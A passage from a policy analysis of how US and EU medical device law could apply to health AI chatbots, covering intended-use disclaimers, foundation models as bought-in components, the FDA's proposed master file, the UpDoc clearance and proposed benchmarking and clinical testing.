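OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the product that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask for help with test results, but OpenAI said in its announcement that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer should not stop the FDA from regulating the product. To determine a product's intended use, the agency may consider its design and the maker's knowledge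 of how customers use it, as well as the maker's claims. OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask its original chatbot about their health. Martin and Peile conclude that any lack of safeguards against use for diagnosis is part of the product's design and therefore evidence of intent.

The last step is the weakest because a company can foresee a use and fail to prevent it without wanting it. By the same reasoning, a search engine might count as a medical device. The FDA would have a stronger case for regulating ChatGPT Health than for regulating most chatbots, because OpenAI gave it a health-related name and built it to read medical records. For a general chatbot, the FDA would have much less to rely on besides users' behaviour.

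Warnings in the chatbots' own answers have also become rare. EMARKETER, a market research company, reports a study in which 26% of AI answers to medical queries carried a disclaimer in 2022 but only 1% did in 2025. The study did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. A company can therefore disclaim medical use on its website while its chatbot answers a medical question without a warning.

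Instructions may not keep a model outside the device definition either. In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 simulated cases as a clinician might, asking for advice and then for more as the patient's condition changed. They included examples of answers that FDA guidance would not treat as coming from a device. They repeated every combination of inputs five times because the same input can produce different answers.

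Both models still gave decision support that would make them devices under the guidance, especially in emergencies. In a case of probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested inserting an intravenous catheter, which would require training. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow their instructions more reliably. Device-like output does not make a chatbot a device in law, because its legal status depends on what the maker intends. But the experiment is a reason for regulators to test whether a product keeps to its stated purpose before accepting that statement.

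European device law also relies on the maker's statement of what a product is for, called the intended purpose. A company that openly claims to give medical advice can break this law. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* describes the way some advice chatbots reach patients in the EU as likely illegal. Products that have a stated medical purpose but can easily go beyond it are harder to regulate. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) examine one in detail in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*.

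Onitiu and colleagues describe a hypothetical product that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients for suspected lung cancer. Its maker intends it for people aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, not for emergencies. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker defines this purpose and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, estimates the risks, reduces them, and then monitors the product. Onitiu and colleagues call this order "forward-walking". But a doctor can ask the same product to rule out a lung abscess, and may get an answer from the model. The doctor is then using the product for a disease for which its maker has neither estimated the risks nor tested the controls.

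Further training doesn't necessarily solve this. In their example, the model invents symptoms of pneumonia that aren't in the patient's notes. Reviewers can penalise false statements about pneumonia, but each statement may be true of pneumonia in general and wrong only for this patient. Training on more lung diseases may also make the product better at tasks outside its stated purpose.

Onitiu and colleagues propose that the maker work backward from what the model can do to how people might use it. The maker would then specify which questions the product may answer and how users should phrase them, record the remaining risks for each task, and monitor for systematic misuse. These steps would supplement the existing process, and they acknowledge that the proposal needs better documentation from model developers. It would improve the lung cancer product, but it applies only to companies whose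 products have a medical purpose, so the maker of a general chatbot could still avoid it by disclaiming that purpose.

### Three ways to close the gap

Lawmakers could judge a product by how people actually use it. Gilbert and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* that language models become medical devices when they enter medical decision making. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) extend similar reasoning to chatbots that behave like therapists in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*. Disclaimers would matter much less under a test of actual use, and the maker's own logs could show how people use the product.

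But the evidence would arrive only after people had relied on the product, and a maker might avoid examining its logs too closely. Lawmakers would also need to set a threshold. A general chatbot might have 500 million conversations a month, 1% of them about the user's symptoms. A rule based on the share of medical conversations would probably exempt it. Yet those 5 million conversations would be 50 times the triage app's total, so a rule based on the number of medical conversations could cover the chatbot and exempt the app.

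A test of foreseeable use would apply from the first day. Makers of medical devices in the EU already have to consider foreseeable misuse, and lawmakers could use the same idea to decide whether a product is a medical device. No large chatbot company could plausibly deny that people will ask its chatbot about their health. But people will also foreseeably ask about law, money and almost everything else, so this test could place a general product under many sets of rules at once. *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, a reply to Onitiu and colleagues, notes that doctors have long used devices and medicines for unapproved purposes, and warns that trying to account for every possible use in advance could make regulation unworkable.

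The remaining option is to accept the maker's stated purpose only if the product's design enforces it. A company that disclaimed diagnosis would have to show that its chatbot declined to diagnose, even after a long conversation or a determined attempt to get a diagnosis. The maker controls the design, and a regulator can test it before release. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, the agency cleared UpDoc in December 2025, a product that converses with users but follows a fixed protocol. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the two sources disagree on how to count such a product. Either way, fixed code can keep a product within its purpose more reliably than instructions to a model.

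Strict limits also have drawbacks. A chatbot that refused every medical question could not tell a bystander how to perform CPR, and people without easy access to a doctor would lose a source of information. Some might turn to a product with fewer limits. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman suggested two alternatives. Regulators could set different rules for clinicians and bystanders, or create a way to authorise general decision support that isn't tied to one condition. He thought the second would probably be easier than confining a model to a single use, but he also thought nobody yet knew how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

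Design limits seem the best of the three tests for products with a narrow purpose, such as the triage app, because the maker can meet them without giving up what makes the product useful. For general chatbots, actual use is a better test, provided that lawmakers count medical conversations in absolute numbers and attach duties that a general product can meet, such as recognising emergencies. Foreseeable use is too broad to decide which products the law covers, but it is a good guide to what a maker should test.

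### How wide to draw the system

After choosing which products to cover, a regulator must decide how much of their surroundings to examine. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, argue that regulators need to review both the finished product and the system around it, including the staff who enter the data, the doctors who respond to the output and the insurers who pay for treatment.

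Their main cautionary example is computer-aided detection for mammograms, software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans. In the early 2000s, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid encouraged its use through payments. A later study found that doctors performed no better with the software, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it. Testing the software alone could not have revealed this.

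Gerke and colleagues also discuss a hypothetical monitor that warns doctors when a patient is about to become unstable. An update lets it warn them 15 minutes beforehand, without increasing false alarms or reducing sensitivity. Despite this apparent improvement, doctors may learn to ignore the alarm if they see nothing wrong when it sounds. Payment rules can also weaken human checks. A regulator might approve a product because doctors can overrule it, but doctors rarely will if an insurer pays only for what the software recommends.

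These examples complicate the FDA's grid, which treats a function as less risky if a professional supervises it. Gerke and colleagues suggest that more autonomous systems may be more predictable, because results depend less on how individual doctors react. A system acting alone can be predictable and still unsafe, since it can make the same mistake every time. But the mammography example is a good reason for the FDA to ask a maker for evidence that supervision works before treating a supervised function as less risky.

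In the full form of their approach, the regulator would authorise a product for a particular hospital, taking account of the hospital's staffing, training and workflow, as well as local insurers and liability law. They compare this loosely with Britain's fertility regulator, which licenses individual clinics to perform mitochondrial replacement and approves each patient's treatment separately. The authorisation would be provisional because the hospital can change even if the software stays the same.

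Gerke and colleagues admit that this is "out of reach for today's regulators". They cite a lack of expertise and resources, political obstacles and the difficulty of controlling human behaviour. The FDA would also have to depart from its principle of not regulating the practice of medicine, and might need new powers. They recommend smaller steps, such as studying how doctors and nurses react to a product, running trials in the settings where hospitals plan to use it, and requiring makers to train users. The FDA had already required a training programme for IDx-DR, an AI product that screens for diabetic eye disease.

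The triage app shows why even these steps matter. The earlier estimate of 20 missed emergencies a month assumed that the nurse recognised every emergency the rule passed on, including 80 a month that the model had missed. If an overworked nurse missed a quarter of those 80, the total would double to 40, or 2% of emergencies, with no change to the app. The hospital employs the nurse, so the app's maker can't guarantee enough staff. But the maker can test how many conversations a nurse can handle safely, state that number as a condition of use, and check whether hospitals keep to it.

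## Treating the foundation model as a component

The triage app's maker writes the system prompt and the nurse rule but buys the model. Medical devices have long contained other companies' parts, such as batteries, sensors and operating systems, and device law has settled rules for them. The FDA's discussion paper would keep that arrangement for foundation models and add a confidential file that a model developer could choose to submit.

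### Who is responsible for a bought-in part

Under US medical device law, the company that makes the finished device is responsible for all of it. The quality regulation in force since February 2026 defines a component broadly enough to include software. It doesn't apply to companies that make only components, although it encourages them to follow its provisions where appropriate. Most of them don't have to register with the FDA either.

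This exemption comes from the FDA's own regulation. Congress included components in the definition of a device, so the agency might be able to narrow the exemption, but a general-purpose model would be an awkward first case. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), developers typically don't create foundation models for an individual product and generally don't intend them for use as devices.

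The law instead requires the device maker to control what it buys. Under ISO 13485, which the regulation incorporates, a maker must choose suppliers based on their record and their ability to meet its requirements, taking into account how much the part matters to the device. It must specify what it is buying, check that the part meets the specification and monitor the supplier. Where applicable, the supplier must agree in writing to give notice before making any change that affects whether the part still meets the specification. FDA inspectors can now also read the maker's supplier audit reports, which the old regulation generally exempted from inspection.

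The standard's purchasing rules cover services as well as components, so it makes little difference that the triage app's model stays on its developer's servers and is arguably a service rather than a component.

There are good reasons to make the device maker responsible. A battery supplier may not know whether its batteries will power thermometers or ventilators, and only the ventilator's maker can determine how reliable they need to be. The arrangement also assumes that makers have some power over their suppliers because a supplier that refuses reasonable terms will lose the sale. This assumption is weak for the triage app, whose maker is probably a very small customer of the model developer. Hall Render recommends that companies review their contracts and technical controls for versioning, audit rights, notice of updates, incident response and contingency plans. A large device company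 might obtain all of these, but a start-up may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

The maker could avoid some of this dependence by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers. Nobody else could then change the model, and the maker could test it as often as it liked. But the maker would still know little about how the developer trained the model, and it might have to settle for a less capable one.

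Health care providers want the responsibility to stay with technology companies. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that providers' lobby groups have told the FDA that the makers of generative AI tools are best equipped to evaluate them. The component rules already give the triage app's maker, not the hospital, the duty to show that the app is safe. But the providers' argument applies equally well to the model's developer, who knows things about the model that the app's maker can't find out.

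### What a maker must do with bought-in software

Two documents describe in detail the work of using outside software in a medical device. The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, first issued in 1999 and last revised in 2023, covers generally available software whose life cycle the device maker doesn't fully control. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has a similar category called software of unknown provenance, which also includes older software without adequate development records. A foundation model from another company fits both categories. Neither document is legally binding in the United States, but device makers commonly follow both to support their submissions.

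Both documents require more work when a failure could do more harm. IEC 62304 has three safety classes, and the highest, Class C, is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. The triage app would probably be in Class C, since it could advise a patient who is having a heart attack to stay at home.

The maker first has to identify the software by its title, manufacturer and exact version. With an ordinary code library, it can keep a copy of the file and check that every installation matches. The triage app's maker can record only the version name that the model developer provides. The developer may be able to change filters, hidden instructions or the numerical precision at which the model runs without changing that name. Some developers offer dated versions that they promise not to alter, which solves much of the problem until they withdraw the version. Updates that arrive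 without notice fall under change control.

The next step is to write down what the software must do and what it needs to run. The complete requirement for a library that sorts lists is that it must return the same items in the right order, and a tester can check any result against that. The triage app's maker can require the model to miss no more than 5% of emergencies, but this requirement applies to a large set of conversations and doesn't define the right reply to any one of them. Doctors would have to judge individual replies, and they might disagree.

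Lenz identifies the same problem in the FDA's discussion paper. Device makers normally derive the criteria for passing a test from design inputs, the requirements they set before building the product. The paper discusses criteria at length but doesn't explain how to write design inputs for generative AI, and Lenz argues that this question should come before questions about risk and assessment. Even a willing model developer may be unable to fill the gap. The FDA noted in 2024 that training datasets are often too large for developers to know everything in them, and that information from outside a medical field can influence a model's answers within it.

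After setting requirements, the maker analyses how the software could fail and what harm would follow. The triage app can detect at once when the model returns nothing, and it can also detect a reply in the wrong format. A fluent reply that tells someone with a heart attack to lie down and rest is much harder to catch, because it has the same form as good advice. The app would need a second way to judge the patient's condition, and the nurse rule is only a crude one.

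When makers assign a safety class to their software, IEC 62304 has them assume that it will fail, because the probability of software failure is so hard to estimate. The same assumption is a useful test of the model. If the model missed every emergency, the app would miss 400 of the 2,000 monthly emergencies, or 20%, even with a nurse who recognised every case, because the nurse rule catches 1,600. With the working model and the more favourable version of the rule, the app misses 20.

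The maker must then limit the effect of a failure. For Class C software, the standard requires the maker to identify where parts of the software must be kept separate and to show that the separation works. The triage app could apply the nurse rule to the patient's own words before the model receives them, so that a model failure couldn't disable the rule. If the model didn't reply in time, the app could display a fixed message with the emergency number.

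These measures deal well with an outage but not with bad advice. Makers can often design a device to stay safe when a purchased part stops working. To do the same for the triage app, the maker would have to send all 100,000 monthly conversations to nurses, which would leave the app with little purpose. The model performs the app's main safety task, and the rest of the software can catch only some of its mistakes. In this respect, the model is more like the sensor in a thermometer than an operating system. However, a sensor usually comes with a data sheet that states its accuracy over a range of temperatures.

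Finally, IEC 62304 requires the maker to check the supplier's published list of faults for the version it uses and decide whether any could lead to harm. For an ordinary library, the list might include a function that returns the wrong date in leap years. Anyone can reproduce such a fault, and the supplier can usually fix it without affecting much else. Model developers publish test results and general limitations, but the app's maker couldn't learn from a general warning about mistakes that the model treats "an elephant is sitting on my chest" as a joke.

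A complete list of failures isn't possible, because people can describe the same symptom in countless ways and some failures may occur only with this app's system prompt. Further training to correct one failure can also cause others. The maker can keep its own list by adding every missed emergency it discovers to a permanent set of tests. This is worthwhile, but the list will contain only failures somebody has noticed.

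The FDA's off-the-shelf guidance goes further for the riskiest devices. It recommends that the device maker audit the software developer's methods. If an audit is impossible and the remaining risk is high, the software may not be appropriate for the device. Applied strictly, this advice would rule out many products that rely on a closed model for life-or-death judgements. The discussion paper is more permissive. It accepts that companies will build devices on models they can't inspect, and looks for another way to get information about those models to the FDA.

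### The proposed master file

That other way is a Foundation Model Device Master File. The FDA already has a master file programme, through which suppliers give it confidential information about materials, parts or processes. According to the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA had already suggested using the programme for a model that is a component of another company's device, in its minutes of a 2024 meeting about an Innolitics project.

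For the triage app, the model developer would send the file directly to the FDA and authorise the app's maker to refer to it. The maker would cite the file in its submission, and FDA reviewers could then read it. Neither the public nor the maker would see the contents unless the developer chose to share them. A company without the developer's permission could not rely on the file.

Hall Render and Innolitics list what the FDA suggests a file might contain. The table gives examples of how a reviewer could use some of this information for the triage app.

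| Possible contents | Use in reviewing the triage app | What the app's maker would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Checking whether the model may have seen the test questions during training | That the app works on new conversations |
| Known limitations and failure modes | Choosing which symptoms and kinds of wording deserve extra tests | That the nurse rule catches enough of the resulting errors |
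| Medical test results, including results for different groups of patients | Finding groups for whom the model does worse | How well the app works for its own patients |
| Safety guardrails | Learning when the model may refuse to answer | That a refusal doesn't leave a patient without help |
| Commitments to give notice of updates, and availability of audit logs | Judging whether the maker could detect and investigate a change | That the maker has a procedure for doing so |

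The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that each device maker would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective. The main reason, given by the law firm WSGR, is that test results for a foundation model alone are unlikely to establish that a device built on it is competent. Two triage apps could cite the same file even if only one had a nurse rule. If the file counted as approval of the model, the maker of the app without the rule could claim credit for safety that its product didn't have.

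Master files would still save work. WSGR points out that reviewers could use one consistent set of information about a model, and that device makers wouldn't have to reproduce information they may not have. If 30 companies built devices on the same model, the FDA could read one description of its training data instead of 30 incomplete ones.

But the proposal helps the FDA more than it helps the device maker. The maker has to analyse the model's failures and design safeguards against them, and the best list of those failures might be in a file that it can't read. A reviewer who learned from the file that the model often misjudges symptoms in young children could ask for more tests, but the maker would have benefited from knowing this before it designed the app. Model developers could reduce the problem by telling device makers about the model's known limitations and keeping only trade secrets,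 such as architecture and training data, in the confidential file.

### Whether developers would file

The FDA doubts that developers have much reason to take part. In a question that Innolitics quotes, the agency refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Preparing a file takes time, and a written record of known failures could be used against the developer in a later lawsuit. Medical devices may also bring in only a small part of a general model developer's revenue.

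Innolitics thinks openness could become a selling point for model developers. It argues that when a developer publishes a summary of its training data, its customers' devices are easier to clear, so device makers might prefer its models. As a consultancy to device makers, Innolitics would itself benefit from better information about models. The argument also depends on competition, because if the most capable model came without a summary, many device makers might choose it anyway and do the extra testing themselves.

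Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compares the proposal to the way the FDA handles drug ingredients. She told MedTech Dive that the maker of a gel capsule may not want to reveal its recipe to a drug company, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug. The comparison fits well on confidentiality but less well on incentives. A company that sells capsules to drug makers has an obvious commercial reason to help them win approval, while a model developer can do well without any medical customers. FDA rules also require the holder of a drug master file to notify the companies that rely on it of changes to the file. For foundation models, the discussion paper lists a commitment to give such notice only as something a voluntary file might include.

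The FDA could strengthen the incentive by asking for more evidence when a device relies on a model without a file. Device makers would then have a reason to favour developers that had filed, and larger device makers might persuade their suppliers to file. But device makers would initially have to pay for the extra evidence, and this would be hardest for small companies with little influence over developers.

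European lawmakers have relied less on incentives. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to give technical documentation to companies that build systems on them, which need it to design safeguards. A similar duty in the United States might need new legislation. Industry and doctors had disagreed about the FDA's general approach before the discussion paper appeared. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, a lobby group for device companies, considered the FDA's existing capabilities sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways for the new technology.

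### Aircraft engines

A regulator could also certify the model separately, as aviation regulators do with engines. In the United States, an aircraft engine has its own type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the Federal Aviation Administration's standards. The engine maker has to put the engine through long endurance tests and show that it can withstand bird strikes and that its casing will contain a broken blade. The certificate includes ratings and operating limits, and the maker must supply installation instructions.

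The aircraft maker can rely on this work but must still show that the engine is safe as installed. For a large passenger aircraft, it must follow the installation instructions and stay within the engine's limits. It must arrange the engines so that the failure of one doesn't prevent the others from working. It must also take precautions against fragments from a broken rotor, even though the engine has passed its own safety tests.

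The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the need for this second assessment. Its engines had their own certificate, but they were larger than those on earlier 737s and Boeing mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software that could push the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after the software responded to false readings from a single sensor. The danger came from how Boeing had adapted the rest of the aircraft to the engines, not from engine failure, and the assessment of the whole aircraft had failed to prevent it.

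Engine certification works partly because a few physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of an engine's operating conditions. If an engine runs safely at the extremes, engineers have good reason to expect it to run safely between them. Language has no comparable scale. A model may recognise a heart attack in a long, complicated message but miss one in a short message with an unusual metaphor. An engine is also built for one purpose, whereas the triage app's model may write computer code and summarise contracts for other customers.

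### What a useful model certificate would contain

A certificate for a foundation model would have to state the conditions under which it applied. For triage, these might include the languages, the patients' ages, the length of the conversations and the permitted answer formats, which made a large difference in the asthma experiment. It would also have to specify which kinds of system prompt it covered. Most products would be excluded if that range were very narrow, but testing a very wide range would be almost impossible.

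Within that range, the developer would have to guarantee some measurable behaviour, such as a maximum share of missed emergencies. The figure that the triage app needs depends on the rest of the app:

highest acceptable model miss rate = target miss rate for the system ÷ share of the model's misses that the rule also misses

Suppose the maker wants the app to miss no more than 1% of emergencies, and the nurse recognises every case that the rule passes on. If the rule catches 80% of the model's misses, the model can miss up to 5% of emergencies, because 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05. If the rule catches only 30%, the model can miss no more than about 1.4%, because 0.01 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.014. A certificate that the model misses no more than 5% would be adequate for the first version of the app but far too weak for the second. The maker would therefore need to test the model and the rule together even if the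 certificate were accurate.

The developer would also have to notify the maker of changes early enough for it to test the new version or arrange to keep the old one. Without that notice, the guarantee might apply to a model that the app no longer used. Covington's lawyers note that the FDA is asking device makers how contracts and technical controls could help them detect and respond to such updates.

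General-purpose developers would struggle to offer a certificate like this for all medical uses. They could more plausibly sell a separate medical version of their model, at a higher price, with fixed weights and a guarantee for a few well-defined tasks. Regulators could also certify developer practices that depend less on the product, such as keeping dated versions unchanged, retaining usable logs and giving notice before withdrawing a model. These practices would let the triage app's maker know which model it had tested, but would not show that the app can recognise a heart attack.

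## Testing the whole system before release

Someone has to test the finished product, and how hard that is depends on how much the product relies on the model. UpDoc, an FDA-cleared insulin app, seems to rely on it very little. The triage app relies on it for the main medical judgement, and the FDA has only begun to consider how to test such products.

### The UpDoc clearance

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin doses. A clinician enters a treatment plan on a website, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient then uses a phone app to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. Fixed rules apply the clinician's plan to these data and calculate the next dose, so the same data always produce the same dose.

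The FDA received the company's 510(k) submission on 29 September 2025 and cleared the product on 23 December, under the number K253281. The predicate was the d-Nav System, an older insulin calculator with the same intended use, in which patients enter their data on a keypad. The comparison table in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists only one difference between the two products, the insulins they support. UpDoc's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, also lists the voice and chat interfaces, the symptom reports and some safety features as differences.

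The company tested whether patients and clinicians could use the product without dangerous errors, and chose patients with varying experience with technology and managing diabetes. It also supplied software specifications, test results, a risk analysis and cybersecurity evidence. It performed no clinical testing for the submission. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) includes earlier clinical research in its chronology of the product, but the FDA's summary cites none.

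Several features limit the harm that bad data could do. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan covers, the plan may change the dose or lock the app. For any other symptom, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Unless the clinician sets a different limit, each adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20%. A patient on 20 units would get a new dose of between 16 and 24 units, even if the glucose reading were wildly wrong. Errors could still build up. Four wrong 20% increases in a row would raise the dose to about 41 units, unless it reached the clinician's maximum first.

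The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company make certain changes without a new submission. The FDA refers to six categories of change in its decision summary but lists five, and the company's summary also gives five:

1. Adjusting default settings and clinical definitions, such as the target glucose range or the symptoms that count as signs of low blood sugar.
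2. Adding newly approved insulins and updating dose ranges.
3. Adding dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting.
4. Changing the interface, for example by adding Spanish or Mandarin.
5. Adding ways to enter data, such as voice commands or a connection to another glucose monitor.

Each change must pass all of the company's software tests and leave the dosing rules deterministic. None of the five categories covers replacing a language model.

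### The language model in UpDoc

In June 2026, six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced that its product was the first cleared software device to use "patient-facing large language models". Two law firms, McGuireWoods and Steptoe, attribute this claim to the company. The FDA's decision summary and the company's 510(k) summary don't mention language models or AI. Both call the part that talks to patients a "Conversation Service".

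If the company's description is right, UpDoc shows that a wrapper can confine a model's influence. Steptoe concludes that the product passed FDA review "by keeping the model away from the decisions". The clinician's plan and the limit on each adjustment apply whatever the model writes, and a reviewer can check them like any other code.

The separation is probably less complete than that suggests. Suppose a patient says their glucose is 115 and the software records 150. With a target range of 80 to 130, the rules might raise a dose they should have left alone. The company says UpDoc only records whether symptoms are present and does not interpret them. But when a patient mentions feeling "a bit wobbly", some part of the software has to classify that as a symptom or ignore it. If a language model does the classifying, the safety lock depends on the model.

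The public documents give no error rate for the conversation, and they don't identify the model, its developer or its version. The company's confidential submission may well have contained all of this. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe UpDoc can't learn from the public record that it contains a language model, let alone how well the model records what patients say. A review of a whole system can therefore tell the public almost nothing about the model. This matters less if the company tested the conversation thoroughly, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

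### Clearing AI by comparison with older devices

UpDoc reached the market through 510(k) clearance, the usual route for AI devices. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026), a legal scholar at Ohio State University, finds that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices the FDA had allowed onto the market (96%) were cleared this way. Kim thinks this route is wrong for AI.

Under US law, a device is substantially equivalent to a predicate with the same intended use if it has the same technological characteristics, or if it has different ones but is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Kim argues that similar technology means little for AI, because two models with the same architecture can perform very differently. In one experiment Kim cites, researchers repeatedly retrained the language model BERT, changing only the random starting values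 of its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

When an AI device's technology differs from its predicate's, Kim finds it unclear what standard the FDA uses to decide that the device raises no different questions. WRDensity uses AI to assess breast density on scans, but Kim traces its chain of predicates back to 1991 and finds that it includes devices without AI. One study Kim cites found that makers had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3% of AI devices. In another, 70 of 86 AI systems for radiology performed worse on data from outside their training and test sets, and a few lost more than 20% of their accuracy.

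Kim also objects to treating the model as one software function among others. In Kim's view, the software around a model is "a superficial wrapper", and judging a product by it is like judging a drug by the safety of its capsule. This directly challenges the case for regulating systems, but the analogy is weak. Few capsules affect a drug as much as the system prompt affected the results of Litvak's phishing test. In UpDoc, the wrapper's rules calculate the dose, so much of the treatment depends on the wrapper. The analogy fits the triage app better, since its model makes the main judgement. Even there, the clinical testing that Kim wants would cover the model and wrapper together, just as a drug trial tests the drug in its capsule. Kim's evidence is therefore a better argument against relying on predicates than against evaluating whole systems.

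The FDA has defended the 510(k) programme in general terms. In a 2018 statement reproduced in mctlaw's *FDA Overhauls Medical Device Approval Process*, the agency said it had "strengthened and refined" the programme and proposed further steps to help it keep pace with innovation. According to the same statement, 510(k) clearances made up 82% of all the devices the agency cleared or approved in 2017, so the 96% for AI is high but not very unusual. The FDA can also request the data it needs to judge equivalence, and UpDoc's maker had to show that people could use the product safely, so Kim goes too far in describing the route as free of testing requirements.

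Still, UpDoc illustrates part of Kim's complaint. By comparing it with d-Nav, a reviewer can learn a good deal about how it calculates doses but almost nothing about its conversations, because d-Nav doesn't have any. The FDA's proposals for generative AI may not change this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce insists that existing law, rather than a product's place on the new risk grid, should determine whether the product can use a predicate. If the FDA agrees, some generative products will keep using the 510(k) route, and their safety will depend on which tests the agency requests.

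### The ten benchmark elements

The triage app can't copy UpDoc's design, because no fixed rule can reliably turn a patient's free-form description of symptoms into a level of urgency. Steptoe expects later products to let the model make more of the decision. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers how to test them.

Testers of ordinary software try a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. Eglovitch quotes the FDA as saying that for generative AI, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Medical schools face the same problem, since no exam can cover every patient. They test a range of skills, then supervise new doctors in practice. By analogy, the FDA is considering two stages of testing for the finished product before sale. Benchmarking would use standard tests outside patient care to measure how a device performs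 at a particular time. Clinical confirmation would then check the device in real or realistic use.

Innolitics lists the paper's ten benchmark elements, and a maker would choose among them based on the product's purpose and risk. The table's last column suggests what each might involve for the triage app.

| Group | Element | Possible test for the triage app |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Whether it sends people with heart attacks to hospital quickly, without sending everyone with heartburn |
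| Safety | Keeping to its scope | Whether a long or manipulative conversation can make it prescribe drugs, and whether it refuses questions it should answer |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Whether it gives confident reassurance when the symptoms are ambiguous |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Whether its advice follows current guidelines, including those for pregnancy |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Whether it asks about breathlessness when a patient mentions only a tight chest |
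| Clinical proficiency | Handling numbers | Whether it questions a reported body temperature of 47°C |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether a patient who reads poorly understands how urgent the problem is |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Whether the same symptoms in different words lead to the same advice |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Whether it misses more emergencies among older people or speakers of a dialect |
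| Agentic skills | Planning and using tools safely | Relevant only if the app can act, for example by calling an ambulance |

According to Hall Render, the FDA envisages the maker choosing the scope of the tests, the scoring rules, the expert graders and the pass marks in advance. This would stop the maker from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. Any grader, including a language model, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model developer.

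A model may have seen the answers to a published test during training, or models in general may score so highly that the test no longer separates good ones from bad. Innolitics likes the idea of a common test because reviewers could compare scores across products. WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether independent bodies could keep test sets secret, which would make a common test harder to memorize. A common test would still be a poor substitute for tests built around one product's purpose, because it might contain only a handful of conversations like the triage app's.

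The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a related objection to the word "competency". It wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform, and fears that a broader label would imply general, human-like ability. The FDA's proposal already ties the tests to intended use, so part of this dispute is about wording. But the Chamber is right about the underlying risk, because a pass in one setting is much weaker evidence of wider ability for a model than for a doctor. A doctor who recognises an asthma emergency in an oral exam will almost certainly recognise it on a multiple-choice paper, but GPT-5.2 usually failed to recognise it in the multiple-choice format.

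Lenz thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already perform, and that the new names may cause confusion. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some other lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors, so an exam modelled on licensing may look like the FDA is taking over part of their role. The FDA could answer that it would be testing a product for sale, which is its ordinary work.

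### Clinical confirmation

A model that scores well on benchmarks may not perform as well with patients. In the Oxford study, people using a model did much worse than the same model alone. The FDA therefore discusses five kinds of clinical confirmation, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The agency would not require the most rigorous kind for every device.

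The least demanding method is retrospective evaluation, in which the maker runs the device on data from past patients. The next least demanding is shadow deployment, in which the device runs during real care but nobody acts on its output. Both methods suit software that reads scans, because a scan is the same whoever reads it, but they are less suitable for software that holds conversations. A recording from a nurse's advice line contains answers to the nurse's questions, and the triage app might have asked different ones. The maker can use the recording to test whether the app would have judged those answers correctly, but not whether it would have obtained them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would give reliable enough evidence.

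Trained actors who play patients fill that gap because they can answer whatever the app asks, although an actor who has studied a case may describe it more fully than a frightened patient would. In the fourth approach, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases. The fifth is a prospective study, which follows people as they use the device and may randomly assign some to a control group. For the triage app, only a prospective study would show whether patients who read "go to hospital now" went.

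Each of these methods needs a standard for comparison. For open-ended replies, the FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. WSGR adds that the agency asks whether some devices should instead be compared with what would happen without them, such as a delayed appointment or no care. It also notes that testers may need to measure the person and the device together.

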